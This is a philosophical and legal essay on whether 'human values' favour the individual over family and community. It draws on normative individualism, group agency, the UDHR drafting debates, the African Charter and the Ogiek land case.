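# Do "human values" favour the individual over the family and the community?

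## What it means to say that "human values" favour the individual

"Human values" is a general name for the things people consider good, important or worth living by. Psychologists measure them in surveys, and governments and international bodies write them into charters and official lists. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values, use the phrase for whatever those systems ought to respect. Critics object that the phrase is less neutral than it sounds because it takes the individual as its basic unit. In their view, the priorities of families and communities then count only as one person's preferences, with the same standing as a taste for travel.

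An ordinary dilemma brings out how much that objection contains. A company abroad offers an eldest daughter the career she has trained for. Her parents are ageing and need care, and her three younger siblings have always assumed that she would give it. Somebody who complains that "human values" favour her over her family could mean at least four things:

1. Only individuals hold values. The daughter has hers and her father has his, but the family as such has none.
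2. The values on the usual lists concern the individual's own good, such as her success, her freedom or her enjoyment.
3. When her good and the family's conflict, hers wins.
4. Anyone who wants to know what people value asks them one at a time and never asks the family as a body.

The holder of a value is the person or group that has it. The object of a value is what or whom it is about, such as one's own success, one's parents' comfort or the survival of a language. A priority rule determines whose good should prevail when the good of the individual, the family and the community conflict.

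Each step from one claim in the list to the next needs its own argument. Even if only individuals hold values, the daughter may still value her family above herself. She holds the value, but its object is her parents' comfort, and her devotion doesn't become self-interest because she is one person. She may also show partiality, which means giving more weight to the good of her own family than to that of strangers, and this is hardly individualism.

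A list of values can name only personal goods without giving those goods priority. A moral code can recognise the career as a real good for the daughter and still require her to give it up; praising sacrifice presupposes that the person is giving up something worth having. A rule that puts her first can also have the family's backing. A family council can hear everyone and vote as a body that she should go, because its members respect her autonomy, her standing to make the decisions that shape her own life. Conversely, a pollster who questions every member separately may find that they all put the family first.

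### Two ways of putting the charge

Alexey Turchin, a writer on AI safety, objected in 2019 that saying "humans have values" treats separate individuals as the holders of values, although society defines most values and most values describe social behaviour. He suggested that it would be more accurate to say that values have humans, and pointed to the effort that societies make to instil them through schooling, advertising, churches, role models, shaming and punishment.

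The observation about origins is hard to dispute, but it supports the charge less than Turchin supposed, because where a value came from does not settle who holds it now. The daughter learned from her grandmother that children look after their parents, but it is the daughter who lies awake over the job offer. Turchin's remark about professed values is stronger. He noted that people often declare their group's creed as a token of membership, and that their conduct follows it only loosely. If so, a questionnaire sent to individuals may collect the community's answer many times over, and asking people one at a time need not tilt the result towards the individual. He also held that most human values centre on the person who has them, in the way that a hungry man values a meal because he will be the one to eat it. This claim is about what people value rather than where their values come from,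 and it fits awkwardly with his other points because it makes the same values social in origin and self-regarding in content.

Matthew Barnett separated three things that people may mean by "human values": the aims that individuals pursue in their own lives, the rules by which they coordinate with one another, and the cultural values in which societies differ, such as languages, tastes and styles. He drew the distinction to criticise an argument about the dangers of AI, but it also applies here. The charge that "human values" favour the individual seems to fit personal aims best. Barnett described these as generally selfish and as varying across some eight billion people, yet he included wealth and happiness for one's family and friends, so even personal aims are often for somebody else's benefit. Rules, unlike aims, can bind people regardless of what they want, as when a law obliges grown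 children to support their parents.

Two of Barnett's descriptions would still trouble a defender of family and community. He treated social rules as devices that let people get along while pursuing separate ends. Someone who believes in filial duty would answer that the duty is part of being a son or daughter and does not depend on ends the child has already chosen. Barnett also saw no clear reason to call a change in cultural values catastrophic unless it affected laws and institutions, but the last speakers of a language might consider its loss catastrophic even if laws and institutions stayed the same.

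### Whose good counts in the end

A more general doctrine, normative individualism, underlies the four claims. It is the view that only the good of individual people matters in the end, and that groups matter through their members. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, quotes the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns's statement that "individual persons, and only individual persons, are the units of ultimate moral concern." Lyon breaks the doctrine into two parts. The first is that the experience, dignity, suffering and freedom of real human beings, including future people, are what ultimately matter. The second is that all these people have equal moral importance at the outset.

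Normative individualism differs from two other ideas that are also called individualism. Methodological individualism is the view that social events can be explained by the choices and characteristics of individuals. Someone can reject that view and remain a normative individualist, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson does. In psychology, individualism is the tendency to put personal goals first, and collectivism is the tendency to put the goals of one's group first. A person with strongly collectivist habits can still believe that groups matter only through their members, and can work for her family because she loves the people in it.

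Normative individualism does not imply that the daughter should take the job, because her two parents are individuals with equal standing. Much of what people describe as a conflict between the individual and the family is a conflict between one individual and several others, and a doctrine that counts everybody may well favour the others. The doctrine gives no weight, however, to keeping up the family name or house when no living or future person is better off for it. Critics therefore disagree with normative individualism if they want family honour to count for its own sake, but not if they only want somebody to look after the parents.

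Lyon adds that the doctrine allows a good deal of concern for groups. When women in some societies changed the division of roles at home and at work in the middle and later twentieth century, they also changed the choices open to people not yet born. Nobody could have listed those people at the time, so anyone judging the change had to consider what was happening to women as a group, even if the reason for caring lay in the lives of individual women later on. A policy evaluation that measured only effects on existing people would have missed part of what mattered. For Lyon, normative individualism explains why anything matters but leaves open which units a practical judgement should mention.

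### Goods that people can have only together

In "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor attacked the doctrine by examining the goods that people value. He opposed the assumption that every good can be broken down into goods for separate individuals. Readers often place Taylor among the communitarians, who hold that communities form people and that people owe them duties they did not choose. Communitarians and liberals disagree largely about how far such duties may bind people. The argument about shared goods, which people can have only together, can be made without taking a side in that dispute.

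Taylor begins with a case he concedes to his opponents, national defence. It is a public good because an army cannot defend one citizen and leave the neighbours exposed. But its value still consists of separate satisfactions, as Keba (2010) explains in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*. Each citizen is safe, and there is no further benefit to count. The value of friendship is harder to divide in this way. In *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, his teaching notes on the essay, Rothfork asks whether that value can be a personal possession alone. Part of what is good about a friendship is that the friends have it in common, and that part cannot be divided between them.

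Culture and language are Taylor's larger examples. He borrows from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure the distinction between *parole*, a particular act of speech, and *langue*, the whole system that gives the act its meaning. Only individuals speak, but no speaker invents the system, and it is not the sum of everything anyone has said. Taylor thinks culture relates to action as the system relates to speech. People can be honest, witty or good mothers only within a shared understanding of what those things are. If it is good that people can act and choose in these ways, then the culture that makes this possible is also good.

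Rothfork sets out Taylor's answer to the objection that this makes culture merely useful, like a road. Something is a mere means only if we can describe the end without it, so that other means could take its place. A traveller can describe the destination without mentioning the road, but nobody can say what is good about being a musician without mentioning music. The years of practice also change what the musician is able to want.

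From abroad, the daughter can pay for her mother's nurse, baths and medicines, which money buys in separate units, but she cannot send home the Sunday meal at which three generations argue in a dialect that hardly anyone else speaks. If she leaves, she and her mother both lose that meal, and their losses are linked.

Chandran Kukathas, a liberal political theorist whom Keba discusses, gives the individualist reply. He argues that a thing can be valuable only if it is valuable to someone. Groups have no interests apart from those of their members, so the good of a language must ultimately be a good for the people who speak it. Keba doubts that this counts against Taylor, who never claimed that a group enjoys anything independently of its members. Taylor claimed that some goods make no sense if one studies each person in isolation, because some things are good for us together, besides what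 is good for each of us separately.

Keba has a different objection. If culture counts as a good because action depends on it, then whatever culture depends on should count as a good too. That includes brute facts such as death, which every society interprets but none invented, so it is arbitrary to stop at culture. This objection seems to work only against the strongest version of Taylor's view, in which culture has a unique standing that entitles communities such as Quebec to political autonomy. It doesn't undermine the value of friendship or the Sunday meal, because people may value a thing that depends on something else, as bread depends on rain.

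Vuille (2013), in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, raises a more serious objection to Taylor. Vuille draws from Taylor's essay a definition of an irreducibly social good as a social good that nobody can describe as an aggregate of individual goods, and finds that no example fits it, including Taylor's own. He proposes the more modest idea that friendship, love, parties and sporting contests can each be good for one person only if they are good for at least one other. For example, a guest enjoys the party because the others are enjoying it, and a competitor finds the race exciting because the rivals want to win.

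A normative individualist can accept all of this, since every good in Vuille's account is still good for somebody. Vuille admits that the political and moral consequences Taylor drew from his notion then disappear. The account is still useful, because it shows that anyone who counts the daughter's salary and her mother's health separately will leave out goods that exist only between them. Lists of values in which every item belongs to one person therefore have a fault by the individualist's own standard.

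### Can a family hold a view that most of its members reject?

Christian List and Philip Pettit disputed the claim about holders. In *Group Agency* (2011) and in separate work, they argued that some groups have judgements and aims of their own. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held the opposing view, that talk of what a group believes is a metaphor. On his account, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. Likewise, what a family thinks is what all or most of its members think.

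Voting creates a problem for that account. Suppose that the daughter has left, and three other siblings, A, B and C, must decide whether their remaining parent should go on living with them. They agree that the parent should stay if and only if two things are true: the parent needs daily care, and they can give it better than a care home could. They vote as follows.

| | "Our parent needs daily care" | "We can give it better than a care home" | "So our parent stays with us" |
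|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each sibling reasons without error. B thinks professionals would do better, and C thinks the parent can still manage alone. Yet a majority accepts each premise, while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This happens because A and B accept the first premise, A and C accept the second, and only A accepts both.

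Legal scholars were the first to notice this pattern, in courts where judges must find both that the defendant caused a harm and owed a duty of care. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, extended it to any group that tries to act on reasons, and called it the discursive dilemma. The siblings can follow the majority on each premise, so the parent stays, although two of the three disagree. They can follow the majority on the conclusion, so the parent moves out, but the family then accepts two premises that imply the opposite. Or they can keep that conclusion and reject a premise, for instance by declaring that a care home would do better, although most of them think it would not.

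Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can do all of the following: accept every possible combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all voters alike, decide each proposition by the same method using only the votes on that proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

When a decision rests on several premises, a group can end up doing what none of its members favours. Pettit imagines workers who own their company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether they can bear the loss of pay. A majority answers yes to each question, but every worker answers no to one of the three and so opposes the sacrifice. If the group has agreed to let the majority view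 on each premise decide, it will judge that the sacrifice should be made and give up the pay rise.

Pettit thinks that groups with a purpose come under heavy pressure over time to put consistency first. If the siblings tell the hospital in March that their parent needs daily care, and turn down a place in a home in June because they can do better, they cannot announce in September that the parent must leave and expect doctors, or one another, to take them seriously. A group that holds itself to its earlier judgements becomes a group agent, which is a group organised so that it forms judgements and aims of its own. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, says that any agent must have states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and a capacity to act on the world based on both. Courts, companies, churches and states can meet these conditions, but a crowd of pedestrians cannot.

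Individualists have several answers. One is that the dilemma reveals a defect in voting procedures, not a new kind of mind. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test and reaches this conclusion. Its results show no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and it takes the lesson to be about the design of institutions. Another answer is that members can vote strategically. B wants the parent in a home and knows that the premises will bind, so B can vote insincerely that the parent does not need daily care. The first column then fails by two votes to one, and the parent moves out. The "family's view" is now that the parent needs no daily care, which only C believes, and nobody could explain how that view came about without considering what B wanted.

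Both answers weaken talk of group minds, but neither restores Quinton's head count. The siblings who agreed to be bound by the premises, and voted honestly, have a commitment that a poll of their opinions on the conclusion would get wrong. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (June 2026), Spiegel still asks whether groups really exist, so the metaphysics remains open, but the practical point depends little on it.

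List and Pettit themselves give the most telling individualist reply. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations, and Pettit accepts that fixing everything about the individuals and their relations fixes everything about the group. Both also favour human beings when they consider what group agents deserve. Pettit holds that when a member's own priorities conflict with the group's, the human being decides whether to give way. List's answer to whether responsible groups should have rights of their own is a qualified no, and Briggs summarises the pair's position as holding that group rights should be more limited than individual rights.

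Rovane (2014) calls this combination unstable. On Rovane's view, the unity that makes something a rational agent always comes from effort and will, and groups as well as human beings can achieve it, so being human confers no special standing as an agent. Pettit's description of group agents as perceiving and feeling nothing offers a way out. On that description the family, considered as a fourth party beside A, B and C, cannot be lonely, as the siblings' parent can be in a care home. Someone who thinks that only suffering and enjoyment ultimately matter can therefore admit that a family holds values and still deny that it has a welfare of its own to protect.

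List would still let organised groups bear responsibility in their own right. He cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987 with the loss of almost two hundred lives. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. His position is attractive when applied to a household, because the siblings together can owe their parent care even if none of them alone has promised it, and it does not follow that "the family" has a right to the eldest daughter's life.

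### Family, community and state

Critics of individualism tend to mention family and community together. By some definitions a family is a community, since Hoipkemier (2018) counts any group of people united around a common good as one, however briefly it lasts. But the two differ in ways that matter for the charge that "human values" favour the individual. A family is a small group joined by kinship, marriage or long care, whose members know one another and can meet and vote. Pettit's examples of groups with a purpose include friends arranging a joint holiday, and siblings arranging care also qualify. A community in the wider sense is a body of people who share a language, a religion, a place or a way of life, most of whom may never meet. Pettit classes the speakers of a language as a group whose common trait affects how members treat one another but doesn't lead them to act together. Taylor's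 argument therefore suits communities of this kind, which sustain shared goods, while List and Pettit's suits families and churches that have some way of reaching decisions.

The interests of the family and the community can also conflict. The parents may want their daughter to go because her wages would pay for a nurse, while the village, which has already lost most of its young people, may want her to stay. The village's claim on her need not be for repayment. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, quoted in *Charles Taylor's Langue Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's Networks of Giving and Receiving*, holds that people who have depended on others' care may owe care out of all proportion to what they received, and owe it to people who may never give them anything back.

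A state is different from both a family and a community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* notes that some writers use "public good" instead of "common good" to draw attention to the state's authority over who gets what. States have constitutions, records and procedures, which makes them group agents in List's sense, and their judgements can differ from those of their citizens, just as the siblings' collective judgement differed from the opinions of B and C. When a government announces that its people put family before self, that is the government's judgement. Families may agree with it, but the government may also have its own reason to favour it, since daughters who stay at home to care for relatives reduce the demand for public nursing home beds.

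Smaller groups deserve the same suspicion. A, B and C voted in the family's name on where their parent should live, but the parent, who is also part of the family, had no vote.

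## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the African Charter

The people who draft a human rights charter speak for far more people than a national government does, and most of those people neither chose them nor can vote them out. On 10 December 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, thirty articles addressed to all humankind. In 1981 the Organisation of African Unity, the forerunner of the African Union, adopted the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The African Charter gives rights to peoples as well as to individuals, and it lists duties that individuals owe. If talk of human values favours the individual, that bias should be plain in the Declaration, and the African Charter should read like a correction of it.

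### The anthropologists' objection of 1947

The charge of individualism is older than the Declaration. While a UN commission under Eleanor Roosevelt was preparing the text, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, ran a worldwide survey on human rights to help the commission. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) recounts that the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote a reply, which the association's executive board published under its own name.

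The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) first argues that "the individual realizes his personality through his culture". From this the association's board inferred that anyone who respects individual differences must also respect cultural ones, and that individuals cannot be free while the group they identify with is not. The board added that nobody had found a scientific way of ranking cultures by quality, and that moral standards are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grew out of one culture's code would to that extent fail to apply to mankind as a whole. It feared a list of Western European and American values at a time when European states still ruled most of Africa. Asian governments made a related point in their Bangkok Declaration of 1993.

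In its first proposition, the board asked for respect for cultures because individuals develop through them. This reason is surprising in a text that people remember as a defence of culture against individualism. A normative individualist could accept it and add only that a culture which stunts its members loses its claim to respect.

That addition shows where the board's inference is weak. A girl needs some language and some upbringing to develop a personality, but it doesn't follow that she needs every custom of her village, including the one that takes her out of school at twelve. People also develop their personalities by objecting to parts of their culture. The inference has much more force against an outsider who wants to abolish a whole way of life than against a member who wants to change part of one.

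In a 1948 reply, Julian Steward, another American anthropologist, identified a different weakness. The board had conceded that where a state denied its citizens a part in government or conquered weaker peoples, its people's own underlying values might be used to restrain it. Steward suspected that this passage was a loophole for condemning Nazi Germany, and thought it defeated the board's argument. Anyone who decides which of a people's values are the underlying ones is already judging the culture. The third proposition has a further difficulty, since "respect other cultures" is itself a moral standard, and many cultures have not held it.

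The worry about provincial values remains despite these objections. As Hoover describes it in *Rereading the UDHR*, human rights are supposed to get their authority from a moral nature that everybody shares, and lasting moral disagreement threatens to reduce that authority to coercion. But answering this worry does not require treating cultures as beyond criticism, and the anthropologists eventually stopped treating them that way.

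Anthropology News' *AAA Committee for Human Rights Plans Third Declaration* (2014) treats the American Anthropological Association's 1999 declaration as an implicit response to the 1947 statement. In the 1999 declaration, the association took the Universal Declaration as its baseline and committed itself to the rights of "people and peoples everywhere". It accepted a responsibility to protest whenever a society denies its own members, or anyone else, the chance to realise their full humanity. It also included groups in its commitment to respect human differences, "both collective and individual", as quoted in the association's *Third AAA Declaration on Human Rights* (2015), a planning note for a later text. The board had assumed in 1947 that respecting a culture meant respecting the people in it, but by 1999 the association accepted that those people may need protection from their culture.

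### What the Declaration gives to everyone

Nearly every article of the Universal Declaration begins with "everyone" or "no one", so the critics are largely correct about who holds the rights. The things the rights protect are more mixed. Article 23 concerns pay that can support a worker and the worker's family, and Article 25 concerns a standard of living adequate for both. People may own property alone or with others, and practise a religion alone or in community with others. Article 27 covers taking part in the cultural life of the community. Many of these are shared goods in Charles Taylor's sense, like friendship or language, although each person holds a separate right to take part in them.

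The Universal Declaration gives rights to individuals, with the family as the exception. Article 16(3) calls the family "the natural and fundamental group unit of society" and entitles it to protection by society and the state. The paragraphs just before it limit the family's power over its members. Spouses must consent freely and fully to marry, and they have equal rights during the marriage and at its end. A father can therefore invoke Article 16 against an official who breaks up his household, but not against a daughter who refuses the groom he chose.

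Article 29(1) gives everyone "duties to the community" and recognises that people can develop their personalities freely and fully only in the community. This comes very close to Herskovits's first proposition. The drafters did not specify which community or what duties they meant. Article 29(2) permits limits on rights, but only by law, and only to secure the rights of others and meet the just requirements of morality, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society.

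The Universal Declaration would do little to stop the daughter from accepting her job offer abroad. Article 13 gives her the right to leave any country, including her own. Article 25 gives her ageing parents a right to security in old age, but their claim is on society and the state, and no article requires her to look after them. The Declaration leaves her free to decide whether to put her parents first, and a critic who regards filial duty as binding will see that neutrality as favouring her.

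The Universal Declaration does not name peoples or minorities as holders of rights. The General Assembly considered an article on minorities but left it out, and asked for further study in a separate resolution. When the UN turned the Declaration into two binding treaties in 1966, it opened both with the right of all peoples to self-determination. But it gave the right to a minority's culture, religion and language to the persons who make up the minority, "in community with the other members of their group", rather than to the minority as a group.

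### Chang, Malik and Robinson Crusoe

Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon thought harder about the individual and the group than anyone else on the drafting committee. Roth, in *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, reports that human rights scholars increasingly see these two as the Declaration's most important philosophical contributors. Chang wrote plays and had studied under John Dewey, and Malik taught philosophy.

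The critics can most obviously cite Malik, who held that the human person comes before class, race or nation, and that mind and conscience are the most sacred things about anyone. Facing History's *Perspectives on Human Rights Quotations* (2022) reproduces his reasoning. Malik denied that he was setting the state against the individual arbitrarily and asked whether the state was for the individual or the individual for the state. "I say that the state is for the individual", he answered. He added that a group can be wrong just as a person can. Vladislav Ribnikar, the Yugoslav delegate, replied that people become free only through harmony with their community.

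Yet Malik also pressed for the clause on the family. He told his colleagues that society consists of groups, not individuals, and that the family is the first and most important of these groups. He wanted the article to say that the Creator had endowed the family with inalienable rights older than any law. The Soviet delegate objected that many people did not believe in a Creator, and the phrase was dropped. Malik wanted to protect the individual from the state, the party and the nation, and he saw the family as the individual's ally against all three. He therefore saw no conflict in putting the person before the group in one debate and the family before the person in another, though someone whose own family was the problem would see one.

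The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting* (1947) covers the discussion of the preamble and first six articles on 17 June, with Roosevelt as chair, Chang as vice-chairman and Malik as rapporteur. The draft of Article 1 described human beings as having reason. Chang asked for a second quality to be added, which he translated literally from Chinese as "two-man-mindedness", and he offered "sympathy" as an English equivalent. The idea is the Confucian *ren*, whose written character combines the signs for "person" and "two". In the final text, human beings have "reason and conscience". This wording loses the relation to another person that Chang's term required, since someone living entirely alone can still have a conscience.

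Chang told the General Assembly's committee in 1948 that the UN's aim was to raise people's moral stature, not to secure selfish gains for the individual, and that a consciousness of duties was what raised it. He also had the article on duties moved from near the front of the draft to the end, arguing that a text should set out rights before the limits on them. These positions are more compatible than they first appear, since he evidently wanted people to feel their duties but distrusted a document in which a government would read the duties first.

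The committee's sharpest exchange about the individual was over the word "alone" in Article 29. Australia had proposed the word, to say that people can develop their personalities only in a community. The Belgian delegate objected that Robinson Crusoe had managed well enough by himself. The Soviet delegate replied that Crusoe proved the contrary, because he had lived on tools and books saved from the wreck, which other people had made. The word stayed in. The Assembly then adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions from the Soviet bloc, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. The Saudi delegate had objected to the provisions on marriage and on changing one's religion, which allow a person to defy their family or faith.

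The debates show that the drafters of the Universal Declaration did not believe in a self-made individual. They don't address the other half of the complaint, that a community has no standing of its own in the Declaration. The delegates agreed that people need communities but gave those communities almost no rights to claim.

### The African Charter

When African states wrote their own charter, most had been independent for about twenty years, and they had learned from colonial rule that a whole people could be wronged. Senegal's president, the poet Léopold Senghor, urged the experts who met in Dakar in 1979 to draw on African tradition and not merely copy. The Charter, which was adopted in 1981 and entered into force in 1986, has three layers.

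The first seventeen articles of the African Charter contain mostly familiar individual rights, such as those to life, a fair trial, freedom of conscience, property and education. Article 18 describes the family as "the natural unit and basis of society". This is close to the Universal Declaration, but the Charter goes further and requires the state to help the family as the custodian of the community's morals and traditional values. The same article requires the state to eliminate every discrimination against women, but it does not provide for cases where a traditional value is itself discriminatory, such as a rule that widows do not inherit. The African Union's protocol on women's rights, adopted in Maputo in 2003, largely settled this in women's favour by prohibiting harmful practices and giving widows a share in the inheritance.

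Articles 19 to 24 of the African Charter set out the rights of peoples. They state that all peoples are equal and that nothing justifies the domination of one by another. They also recognise a people's rights to existence, self-determination, its wealth and natural resources, development, peace and a satisfactory environment.

Articles 27 to 29 of the African Charter set out the individual's duties. Under Article 27, every individual owes duties to family and society, the state, other recognised communities and the international community, and must exercise rights "with due regard to the rights of others, collective security, morality and common interest". Article 28 requires people to respect one another without discrimination. Article 29, the most specific, requires individuals to work for the cohesion of the family, respect their parents at all times and support them when they are in need.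 They must also serve the national community, avoid compromising the security of the state, strengthen national solidarity, pay taxes and preserve "positive African cultural values" in a spirit of tolerance and dialogue.

This is the first sentence that applies to the daughter. She must maintain her parents if they cannot support themselves, though a monthly transfer from abroad would meet this duty. The wording on the cohesion of the family is more demanding, but it does not establish whether a family holds together better when a daughter stays resentfully or when she leaves with its blessing.

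### When a people holds the right

The drafters of the African Charter deliberately left "people" undefined to keep the term flexible. Land shows why a right of a people is not the same as that right held by every member.

Suppose a government divided a forest among a thousand households and gave each of them title to its own plot. A timber company could buy the plots one at a time at fair prices, and after thirty years there would be no forest, although nobody had violated anybody's property rights. If the people own the forest together, no household can sell its part. A member who moves to the city cannot take a share of the trees with her, and a child born next year will have the same use of them as one born last year. Collective title also has disadvantages for members, because the people may lease out a valley over the objections of the family that lives there, and a widow who needs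 money cannot use her plot to raise it.

Philosophers disagree about what a group's right rests on. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), grounded it in the interests of the members. One beekeeper's interest in a forest where her language and ceremonies continue is too slight by itself to oblige a state to set the forest aside, but the same interest shared by thousands of people may be enough. On this account the group holds the right, but every interest behind it belongs to a person, so a normative individualist can accept it. Others ascribe the right to the group as a body with its own moral standing. Peter Jones, who distinguished the two conceptions in 1999, pointed out that such a group could also claim rights against its own members, as when a religious community insists on how its children are schooled. If the members merely hold a right jointly, no separate body exists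 to make such a claim against them.

### The Ogiek and the Mau Forest

The Ogiek are hunter-gatherers and beekeepers who have lived in Kenya's Mau Forest for as long as anyone can establish. Claridge (2026), in *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority*, puts their number at about 52,000, based on the 2019 census. In October 2009 the government gave them fourteen days to leave. They complained to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the body that oversees the Charter, and in 2012 the Commission took Kenya to court on their behalf. Claridge was the Ogiek's lead counsel for much of the case and writes as an advocate as well as a scholar.

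On 26 May 2017, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights to property, culture, religion, natural resources and development, as well as the ban on discrimination. Kenya had argued that the forest belonged to the state, that other communities also had claims to it, and that the evictions protected a natural ecosystem for all Kenyans. It had also denied at first that the Ogiek were a distinct group, but conceded the point at the hearing.

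Article 14 of the Charter, on property, is listed among the rights of individuals, but the judges held that groups may hold this right too. They divided ownership into the rights to use a thing, to enjoy what it produces and to dispose of it, and found that indigenous peoples' rights over ancestral land need not include disposal. The Ogiek could therefore occupy the forest, hunt in it and gather honey without necessarily being able to sell the land. The judges read Article 17, on culture, to mean that individuals may take part in the life of their community and that the state must protect the community's traditional values.

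The judges treated the right to life differently. The Commission alleged that some Ogiek had died after the evictions for lack of food, shelter and medicine. The judges replied that the right to life belongs to the individual "irrespective of the group to which he or she belongs", and that it covers physical life, not a group's decent existence. They found no violation because nobody had proved that the evictions caused the deaths. On this reading, destroying a people's way of life does not in itself violate the right to life. This is the judgment's clearest example of a harm that the law can recognise only if it treats the group as the victim.

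Discrimination can also target a people as a whole. In 1933 a colonial land commission refused to recognise the Ogiek as a tribe, called them savage and proposed that other tribes absorb them. Only recognised tribes received communal reserves, so the Ogiek were left without land. An Ogiek man could not have complained that an official had passed over his application, because individuals could not apply for a reserve.

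Kenya also argued that the Ogiek were no longer a distinct people because their way of life had changed. They now put up permanent buildings, kept livestock and farmed, and many had become Christians. If group rights protected only an unaltered way of life, each member would have to give up the chance to live differently for the group to keep its rights, and the critics of collective rights would have a strong case. The African Court rejected Kenya's argument. It held that a culture does not have to be static to be distinct, and that some of the changes had come about because Kenya itself had shut the Ogiek out of the forest.

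The judges extended the word "people" to ethnic groups inside a state. Such groups may hold rights to resources or development, but they may not challenge the state's territorial integrity without its consent, so the states that wrote the Charter kept the power to grant or refuse secession.

In June 2022 the judges ordered Kenya to pay reparations of 57.85 million shillings for material loss and 100 million for moral harm, to mark out the Ogiek's ancestral land and to grant collective title to it. Kenya had argued that access to the forest would be enough, but according to Claridge the court now recognised ownership. The money was to go into a community development fund, run by a committee that included representatives chosen by the Ogiek. Divided equally, it would come to roughly 3,000 shillings a head, while the pooled sum might build a school in a place where the Ogiek still speak their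 own language.

A collective remedy needs someone to receive it. Claridge reports that at the compliance hearing in June 2025, Kenya's lawyers described the Ogiek as a community with "different representatives, different views, different visions". That is true of every community, but it raises a fair question about who may sign for the land. The Ogiek have been answering it in practice, as their ten communities have agreed boundaries, drawn up registers of members, formed land committees and written bylaws for looking after the forest. In Christian List and Philip Pettit's terms, a population with a common way of life is turning itself into a group agent, partly because a court offered it something that only a group agent can hold.

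Whether individual members benefit from collective title depends on who sits on the land committees. Ogiek Peoples' Development Program, Land is Life and MADRE's *Joint Submission to the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women* (2026) addresses the position of Ogiek women. Kenyan rules now call for inclusive land committees, but these committees operate on land that the law already recognises as a community's. Until Kenya titles the forest, Ogiek women have no committee seat to claim and no recognised legal basis for using the land. Recognising the people's collective right would therefore also advance the women's rights. Once the title is granted, the women will also need rights within the community, which a collective title does not supply.

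The Ogiek have not yet received title to their land. In October and November 2023, armed forest and wildlife guards burned Ogiek houses and schools and drove out more than 700 people, according to Claridge, or more than 700 families, according to Ogiek Peoples' Development Program, Land is Life and MADRE. In May 2024, a Kenyan court dismissed the Ogiek's claim to the forest because the government had gazetted it as public land. In *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* (2025), the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found in December that Kenya had not shown that it had taken any step towards paying the money, had not titled the land and had not even published the judgments. The Court rejected Kenya's explanation that a political transition had hindered publication.

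The judges gave Kenya six months to report on its progress, and the report was still pending when Claridge wrote. Mbenywe (2026), in *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting*, quotes the Ogiek leader John Samorai, who saw "no meaningful or positive shifts in land rights". Sayagie reports in *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund* that Kenya's Treasury has since begun to consult the public on draft rules for managing the award. Obare reports in *Ogiek's fight for community land rights* that a separate Ogiek community, at Chepkitale, has won back its ancestral land rights in court. Kenyan courts can therefore deliver such rights, but the Mau Forest is worth a great deal to other people.

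### Persons through other persons

A philosophical dispute about the nature of persons underlies the Charter's duties. John Mbiti, a Kenyan scholar of religion, summed up a widespread African outlook in the sentence "I am because we are". The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti developed the boldest theory of this outlook in "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984).

Menkiti argued that Western philosophers define a person by some feature the individual has alone, such as reason, will or memory. In the African view as he presented it, the community defines who is a person, and people achieve personhood in stages. A newborn is a human being but hardly yet a person, and becomes one through naming, initiation, marriage, parenthood and steadily meeting obligations. An elder is more fully a person than a youth, and some people fail to become persons at all. Menkiti concluded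 that African societies are organised around duties and Western ones around individual rights.

If Menkiti is right, the eldest daughter has misdescribed her choice. She thinks of herself as already a complete person, weighing a career against her parents' needs. Menkiti would say that looking after them is part of how she becomes a person, so the self she hopes to develop abroad would be a lesser one. This view explains why duty can feel fulfilling rather than like a sacrifice of fulfilment. More alarmingly, if the community confers personhood by degrees, then an infertile wife, an unmarried man or a dissenter has less of it, and it is unclear what protects them from those who have more.

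Kwame Gyekye of Ghana criticised Menkiti on this point. Drawing on the thought of the Akan people, he agreed that human beings are social by nature and owe duties they did not choose. But he argued that people also have reason, a moral sense and a capacity to choose, which the community cultivates but does not create. These capacities enable people to step back from the community's values and reject them. Gyekye observed that when the Akan say a cruel man "is not a person", they are condemning his conduct, and do not mean that he no longer deserves to be treated as a human being. He liked a proverb that compares the clan to a cluster of trees, which look like one mass from a distance but turn out, up close, to stand separately.

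Gyekye called his position moderate communitarianism and claimed to give the individual and the community equal moral standing. Bernard Matolino objected in 2009 that the position is barely moderate. Gyekye expected people in a communitarian society to care more about duties than about rights, and he allowed the common good to override rights at times, so in a hard case the daughter might fare no better under his view than under Menkiti's. The objection has some force, because equal standing doesn't settle which side takes priority in a conflict. But Gyekye, unlike Menkiti, gives her a reason to think that her own doubts about the duty count as evidence.

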